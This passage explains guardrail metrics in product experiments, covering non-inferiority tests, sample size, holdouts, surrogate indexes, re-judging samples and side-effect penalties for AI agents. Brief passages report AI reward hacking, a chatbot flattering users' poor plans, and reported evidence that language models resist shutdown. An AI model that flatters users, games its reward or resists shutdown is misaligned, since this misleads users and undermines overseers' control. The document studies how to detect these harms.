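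Guardrails can help engineers improve a change as well as block it. Bing (2013) tested extra links inside its advertisements, aiming to raise revenue without making users less engaged. Revenue rose, but the user measures got worse, probably because the advertisements took up more of the page. Engineers then showed fewer advertisements per search on average. The new version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no measurable harm to users.

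At the music company Spotify, the decision follows a fixed rule, which Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) set out in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. The company's system recommends releasing a change only if:

- at least one success metric has clearly improved
- every guardrail metric has passed a test showing that any loss is tolerably small
- no metric has clearly got worse
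- the experiment itself passes its quality checks.

In one example, a team wants people to listen to more music. It tracks podcast listening as a guardrail, since the change might just move listeners from podcasts to songs. The team also checks whether the app crashes for more users.

The quality checks prevent both false successes and false alarms. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Wikimedia Foundation test in which rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to have a −15 percent effect. Staff found this implausible. An outside statistician noticed that the new version's share of the data, which should have stayed at 50 percent, had drifted between 50 and 100 percent because of a software fault.

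### Why a successful test can miss harm

Teams usually make a trial just large enough to detect the improvement they hope for. Side effects are often smaller, so detecting them takes far more participants.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues give a simple rule for the number of people needed in each group. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, it is:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the usual rate of the outcome and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting. The rule gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of that size at the 5 percent significance level.

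Suppose a help desk tests a chatbot. Normally 5 percent of customers buy an upgrade each month, and the manager hopes the chatbot will raise this to 7 percent. Detecting that increase takes 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or 1,900 people per group. Normally 5 percent of customers also cancel their subscriptions each month, and the chatbot annoys enough people to raise this to 5.5 percent. Detecting that increase takes 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005², or 30,400 people per group. The rise in cancellations is a quarter of the size of the hoped-for rise in upgrades, so detecting it takes sixteen times as many people.

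With only 1,900 customers per group, the test has about an 11 percent chance of detecting the extra cancellations, so the manager will probably report higher sales and no significant change in cancellations. For a company with a million customers, the half-percentage-point rise means 5,000 more cancellations a month.

CAST detected the increase in deaths because it was so large. By the same rule, detecting a rise from 3.5 to 8.3 percent takes a few hundred patients per group, and the trial had about 750. If the drugs had raised deaths to only 4 percent, the trial would almost certainly have missed the increase.

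Even very large websites can't measure every effect they care about. Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, ran eight experiments on common design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users. That was still too few to measure effects on revenue and purchases in a practical amount of time, so they used substitutes such as clicks and items added to a basket. Running an experiment for longer doesn't always make the estimates more precise, as Kohavi and colleagues found for several key metrics at Bing.

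Small tests exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. A published test of 919 website visits found that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55 percent. Three repeat experiments, each with more than two thousand times as many users, gave estimates between 0.16 and 0.73 percent, none of them significant. An alarming side effect in a small trial therefore needs a larger trial to check its size.

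### Showing that harm is small

An ordinary statistical test assumes that nothing has changed and checks for evidence against that assumption. A small or careless trial produces little evidence of any change, so it can easily pass a guardrail.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The company decides how much deterioration it could tolerate, called the *non-inferiority margin*, and the change passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. If the help desk sets a margin of half a percentage point for cancellations, two trials might go like this:

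| | 1,900 people per group | 30,400 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations without the chatbot | 95 | 1,520 |
| Cancellations with the chatbot | 97 | 1,550 |
| Rise in the cancellation rate | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Largest rise the data allow | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Ordinary test for harm | Passes | Passes |
| Non-inferiority test | Fails | Passes |

The observed rise is the same in both columns. The smaller trial fails because the true rise could easily be more than half a point. (The fourth row uses a one-sided 95 percent limit.)

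Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, which can't be determined statistically. A half-point increase may be acceptable for cancelled subscriptions but not for deaths, and a team that wants to launch has a reason to ask for a wide margin. Setting the margin before the trial at least makes it harder to adjust it to fit the result.

### Too many guardrails

Adding guardrails causes trouble in two ways, depending on the kind of test.

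If a company checks 20 unrelated metrics for deterioration, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 64 percent even when nothing has got worse. Staff who see an alarm in most experiments may learn to ignore the alarms, like the endoscopists who stopped responding to boxes on folds of bowel. Spotify's method divides the total permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, so with 20 tests and a total of 5 percent, each gets 0.25 percent. This reduces false alarms but makes each test less likely to detect a real harm.

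Requiring a change to pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail makes it too hard to release a good one. If each of ten independent tests has an 80 percent chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11 percent. The company needs a larger trial to fix this. Schultzberg and colleagues show that it doesn't need a stricter significance level, because a harmful change would have to pass every test. With ten guardrails and an 80 percent target for the whole decision, their formula requires each test to have about a 98 percent chance of passing a harmless change. That takes a little over twice as many people as giving each test an 80 percent chance.

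A short list of guardrail metrics for serious harms, each measured on enough people to detect the harm, is therefore more useful than a dashboard of 50 metrics. Other metrics can still suggest questions for later experiments without blocking a release.

### Long-running comparison groups

Some harms take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Greg Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements at Amazon won their A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed on the site for months before staff could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and long-term revenue.

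A company can look for such effects with a *holdout*, which keeps some users on the old version after everyone else has switched to the new one. Kohavi's *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years* describes a holdout at Bing that kept 10 percent of eligible users out of all experiments and changed once a year.

A holdout can also reveal harm that builds up from many small changes. If 20 changes each raise cancellations by a tenth of a percentage point from a base of 5 percent, a trial of any one change would need about 760,000 people per group to detect the increase. If the effects add up, the total increase is 2 points, and a comparison with people who received none of the changes would need only 1,900 people per group.

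Holdouts have drawbacks. People in the holdout miss real improvements, which may be unacceptable in medicine. If Bing replaces the group every year, it can't follow the same untouched users for three years. A holdout can't isolate people from changes that affect everyone, such as political parties writing their posts to suit Facebook's new feed.

It also helps to wait for more data before trusting an early trend. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment whose cumulative result started below zero and improved over the first four days, so that a straight line through the points would be positive by the sixth. They warn that such trends often result from how cumulative averages behave. A manager who takes the trend as a sign that users are starting to like a bad change may be looking at noise.

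### Predicting long-term effects

When nobody can wait for the real outcome, researchers can try to predict it from several early results. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a *surrogate index*, which works in four steps:

1. Researchers find older data that include both the early results and the long-term outcome.
2. They use these data to build a formula that predicts the outcome from the early results.
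3. They apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment.
4. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

For a job-training programme in California, people's employment over the first year and a half was enough to give a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

An index uses more information than a single surrogate, but it depends on two strong assumptions. The early results must capture every way the treatment affects the outcome, and the relationship between those results and the outcome in the old data must still hold. An index built from heart recordings and patients' symptoms would have missed the deaths in CAST.

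In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still does harm. This can happen because the treatment has a separate harmful effect, as the heart drugs did. It can also happen when another factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome, so that changing the surrogate doesn't improve the outcome and nothing offsets even a small harm from the treatment.

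A less obvious cause is that the treatment improves the surrogate in the wrong people. Suppose an app sends exercise reminders. Half its users are already fit and would gain little from more exercise, while the other half are unfit and would gain a lot. The reminders encourage the fit users but irritate the unfit ones.

| | Change in weekly exercise | Health points per extra 10 minutes | Change in health |
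|---|---|---|---|
| Fit users | +40 minutes | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Unfit users | −20 minutes | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | +10 minutes | 0.55 | −0.8 |

In this invented example, exercise is good for everyone and the app increases average exercise, yet average health falls. The company could find the problem by looking at the two groups separately, without waiting for anyone to become ill.

### Breaking results down by group

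Separating groups is also one of the simplest checks on a system already in use. Suppose the help desk's chatbot solves more problems in June than it did in January:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions solved | 450 of 500 (90%) | 704 of 800 (88%) |
| Hard questions solved | 250 of 500 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| All questions solved | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 794 of 1,000 (79%) |

The chatbot got worse at both kinds of question, but the total rose because people with hard questions stopped using it, which may also be a side effect. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. Manheim cites a real example from education, where some areas had worse average results than others but served every group of pupils better.

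Researchers can break down results only by groups that somebody has recorded. They could find the hospital cost algorithm's bias only because they had records of patients' race and health. Small groups also give imprecise results. If a trial is split into ten equal groups, a harm within one group must be about three times as large as one across the whole trial to be detected reliably. Checking many groups again raises the risk of false alarms, so a surprising result in one group needs confirmation with new data.

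### Testing people without the tool

An organisation can look for deskilling by having people work without AI on randomly chosen days or tasks and recording those results separately. The Turkish trial of AI tutoring gave students an exam without AI for a similar purpose.

Collecting enough cases during routine work is hard. By the sample-size rule, detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate as large as the Polish study's takes about 900 colonoscopies in each period. All the endoscopists in that study together performed fewer than that, so a hospital can't learn much by testing one doctor for a month. Prepared tests, such as a fixed set of videos containing known polyps, would be quicker and put no patient at a disadvantage, but doctors may search more carefully when they know they are being tested.

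People may also refuse to work without a tool they like, as some developers did in METR's later trial. Employers may meet less resistance if they schedule unaided work from the start than if they introduce it after two years.

### Re-judging a random sample

An organisation can use a cheap measure for all its work and have experts judge a random sample of that work each month by a stricter standard, which is more expensive. The most useful thing to track is the gap between the two results and whether it is growing.

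| | Chatbot answers rated good by customers | Sampled answers rated good by experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Month 4 | 85% | 76% | 9 points |
| Month 8 | 91% | 68% | 23 points |

In month 4 of this hypothetical example, customers' ratings have stopped tracking quality, but nothing has got worse. By month 8, the ratings are still rising but the experts' assessments of quality are falling, as the gold score did in OpenAI's reward-model experiment.

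The sample has to be random, because a sample of complaints would leave out everyone who was satisfied with a wrong answer. It also has to be large. With 200 answers a month, two months could differ by almost 9 points by chance alone, so the experts' 8-point fall might be due to chance. With 800 answers, the difference due to chance shrinks to about 4 points. A company that can't review 800 a month could combine several months, but it would detect problems later.

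Experts also make mistakes, as METR found with software maintainers. Including some work of known quality in each sample, without telling the experts which it is, shows how strict they are and whether their standards are changing over time.

The experts must also look for something that customers miss, for example by checking the chatbot's claims against independent evidence.

### Letting people stop a release

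People sometimes notice problems that no metric covers. Manheim suggests combining numbers with human judgment, and compares a rough warning to a noise from a car engine. A driver can seldom tell from the noise which part has failed, but it is very good evidence that something has.

Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's testers warned that the model felt slightly off, and the company has since said that qualitative evidence alone can block a launch. This policy will work better if a warning leads to a specific task. For example, any expert tester could delay a release for three days, during which the team must turn the concern into a test. In this case, the team might give the model 100 bad business plans and count how many it praises.

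Judgment has its own biases. A tester may dislike a style that most users would find helpful, and Manheim notes that people can influence subjective ratings by flattering the rater. Limiting how long a warning can delay a release reduces the harm from a mistaken warning. But managers could wait out the three days and release the model anyway, so somebody outside the product team should decide whether the test has resolved the concern.

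### Penalties for side effects in AI agents

An AI agent acts many times before a person checks the result, so researchers have tried to make its score reward caution. But nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. A robot told to carry a box across a room might knock over a vase that its designers never thought to mention.

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making situations harder or impossible to reach, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room and a vase can be whole or broken, giving four possible situations. All four stay reachable if the robot goes round the vase, but breaking it makes the two with a whole vase unreachable. In the simplest version, the penalty is the share of situations made unreachable, which here is one half.

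*Attainable utility preservation*, from Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, looks at goals instead of situations. Designers give the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

score = task reward − λ × average change in attainable reward

The change is the size of the difference from doing nothing, whether up or down, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the direct route earns the robot 10 points and the detour earns 9. Breaking the vase on the direct route lowers what the robot could earn on one of three extra goals by 6 points and doesn't affect the other two, so the average change is 2. The detour changes none of them. The direct route then scores 10 − 2λ and the detour still scores 9, so the robot takes the detour whenever λ is above one half.

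Because the penalty also applies to increases, it discourages an agent from gaining abilities it doesn't need. A reachability penalty applies only to losses.

Both methods depend on what the agent compares its actions with. An agent that uses the starting state may try to stop people from changing things, even when they are only taking food off a conveyor belt to eat. An agent that uses a world in which it had never acted may undo its own good work. For example, a robot that has saved a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt could reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this, but it can miss harm from an earlier choice. If λ is too high, the agent's safest choice is to do nothing.

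The early tests used tiny grid worlds with a few objects. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world of living patterns that an agent can easily destroy by accident. Given one random extra goal, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest drop in performance. This showed that the method could work without a designer naming the things to protect. But a simulated world has clear rules, and researchers can count every pattern the agent destroys.

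In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a new way to keep a trained system close to one whose behaviour people already accept. Chatbot developers commonly do this by penalising differences between the two systems' choices, whereas the new method penalises differences in the situations those choices lead to. It prevented reward hacking better in four realistic settings, including training a language model on human preferences. However, it needs an acceptable system to start from, and any side effects that system already has would remain.

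These penalties work better for physical damage and deleted files than for most harms in the six cases. When a chatbot tells a user that his restaurant plan is brilliant, it measures no loss in its own options. To protect the user, the penalty would have to cover his options too, and the designer would need a model of his savings and judgment.

### Stopping when things get worse

Most of these methods help only if somebody acts on the result. Neth discusses a strategy he calls "chill optimization", in which people start to optimise the best proxy they can find. If things start to get worse overall, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again. They need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, not its exact size.

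This advice is sensible, but its last condition is a weakness. Neth points out that the true value may depend on things nobody can measure, that harm may arrive late, and that a decline may have another cause. If a hospital's results get worse after it adopts an AI tool, the cause could be the tool or a flu epidemic. The tool might even be helping, but not enough to offset the epidemic.

A randomised comparison group solves much of the problem of identifying causes, since the epidemic affects both groups. Re-judging a sample can reveal changes that the routine measure misses. Delay is harder to deal with, because by the time a company sees that its staff have lost a skill or that customers have left, stopping the system may not reverse the loss. If a harm would be hard to reverse, it's safer to extend a system to a few people at a time than to rely on stopping later.

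Frequent checks can also lead a team to stop a trial too soon. If the team tests for harm ten times during the trial at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost one in five. Some statistical tests account for repeated checks, and Schultzberg and colleagues use them in simulations that check for deterioration ten times as the data arrive.

Stopping an AI system also requires that the system allow it. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers shutdown an easier problem than designing a perfect proxy.

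### When a guardrail becomes a target

A limit can change behaviour like any other measure. Manheim gives an example from the safety specialist Steven Shorrock. Regulators limited the hours that airline crews could work, and airlines had to record them. Airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours.

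The same thing can happen with a non-inferiority margin. Suppose the help desk permits each update to raise the cancellation rate by up to half a percentage point. If a team makes ten updates that each raise it by 0.4 points, each update is within the margin, but the rate goes from 5 to 9 percent. Even without cheating, a team under pressure to increase sales will naturally choose changes that use up the margin.

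The company can prevent this by giving the team one margin for the whole year and comparing cancellations with those in a holdout group that has received none of the updates. If the margin is 0.5 points and the first update raises cancellations by 0.4, the team has 0.1 left.

It's harder to stop people from improving the guardrail metric without improving what it's meant to measure. A help desk could lower its cancellation rate by hiding the cancel button. Manheim suggests keeping some measures secret or choosing them at random, which makes them harder to game. But people gradually work out what a secret measure contains, and they may reasonably object to being judged by rules they can't see. Having experts re-judge a random sample of cases avoids much of this problem, because the company can publish the standard and keep secret only which cases the experts will examine.
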